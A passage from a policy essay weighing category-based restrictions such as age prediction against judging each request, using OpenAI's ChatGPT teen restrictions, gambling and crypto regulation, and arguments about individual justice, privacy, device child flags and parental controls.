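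Adults wrongly placed in the category also have a less certain way out. In January, OpenAI promised all of them an age check, but some accounts are ineligible for it. An adult with one of these accounts stays restricted until OpenAI's prediction changes, though the ineligibility may be temporary.

Over about a year, OpenAI has applied its category rule to more people and more topics. Most of this is better described as expansion than drift, because the rule was based on age from the start. Weapons may be an exception, since OpenAI may have begun there by judging requests or testing ability and later switched to a rule about age.

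Some other systems have moved away from status. China's final rules required somewhat less close supervision of users than the draft did, and Britain's Gambling Commission discouraged betting companies from stopping accounts automatically over a single court judgment. The FCA's quiz made ability the condition for buying cryptoassets. In each case a government or regulator applied the pressure, which suggests that companies might not have moved on their own. Governments can also push toward status, as with the £2 limit.

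Companies could provide much better evidence by reporting each year how many restrictions they based on a user's category and how many on a particular request. Anyone could then see which share was growing. Constantin notes that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include these figures.

### Whether a category rule is wrong

Even if there is pressure toward status, at least for age, it may be harmless. Critics of category rules often appeal to individual justice, the idea that each person should be judged on her own qualities and circumstances rather than by generalisations about people like her. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

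Taken strictly, this idea rules out much more than age limits, because even a personal score is based on how other people with similar data turned out. A 40-year-old woman studying for the school exams she missed might ask for help with quadratic equations at nine in the evening, and so might a 15-year-old boy. The classifier would treat them alike, which looks consistent, but only because it has no record of the difference between them.

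A more accurate classifier therefore does little for someone who wants individual justice. She needs a person who can consider evidence the classifier lacks and change the result because of it. That is a good reason to have human reviewers, as long as they do more than confirm the user's category.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a related argument that judges' growing use of predictive algorithms is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. The algorithms' authority comes from facts about populations, whereas the law's view of a person has historically been credible because it was based on careful evaluation of that person. This is a strong objection to a court that would let a surgeon amputate C's leg because of a risk score. A chatbot company has much less power. A 17-year-old who cannot get a violent role play from ChatGPT keeps her legal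 rights and can borrow a violent novel from the library, so the company owes her a less thorough inquiry than the High Court owed C.

Privacy is the best argument for an age limit. To find out whether the 17-year-old could handle everything she asked for, a chatbot would have to question her about her moods, friends and reasons, perhaps several times a day, and the company would hold the answers. An age limit requires only her age. She can find out in advance what the limit covers and when it will end, and nobody has to assess her mind. Many teenagers would probably choose the age limit.

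A category rule can work with very little information. Ambrose proposes that Congress require device operating systems to include a "child flag", which parents could turn on when they set up a phone. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for children. Adults would not have to prove anything, and chatbots would not have to collect more personal information. The flag would do nothing for children whose parents never turned it on. If it signalled only that the user was underage, apps would treat an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old the same way.

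Ambrose also wants better parental controls, which could allow some individual judgement without the company assessing each user. A father who knows his daughter can give her more freedom at 16 than he gave her brother. This depends on parents taking part, and OpenAI has not relied on them. Ann O'Leary told reporters that the teenage version should be safe "even if you don't use parental controls", according to Republic World. That is sensible for children whose parents are absent or careless, but it means protection depends mostly on the category rule.

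The privacy argument is stronger when a user's category is known than when it is predicted. OpenAI continually analyses how its unverified users behave and applies a category rule to those it judges to be minors. This intrudes on users in some of the ways constant assessment would, without establishing whether they are able to decide.

A predicted category is easier to defend if people know when it applies to them, can correct mistakes and lose only a few choices. ChatGPT for Teens partly meets these conditions. Users can check in their settings whether OpenAI treats them as under 18, and those treated as under 18 can still use most of the service. But not every adult can correct a mistake, and the list of closed topics is growing.

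These conditions are much harder to meet for adults a company believes are addicted or distressed. They may never learn that the company has put them in a category, and they have no document to get them out of it. To find them, the company has to monitor everyone's messages or bets, so even with a category rule it constantly assesses every user. If the company is worried about what a user has just written, its chatbot can ask her about it or offer help that she is free to decline, without restricting her account.
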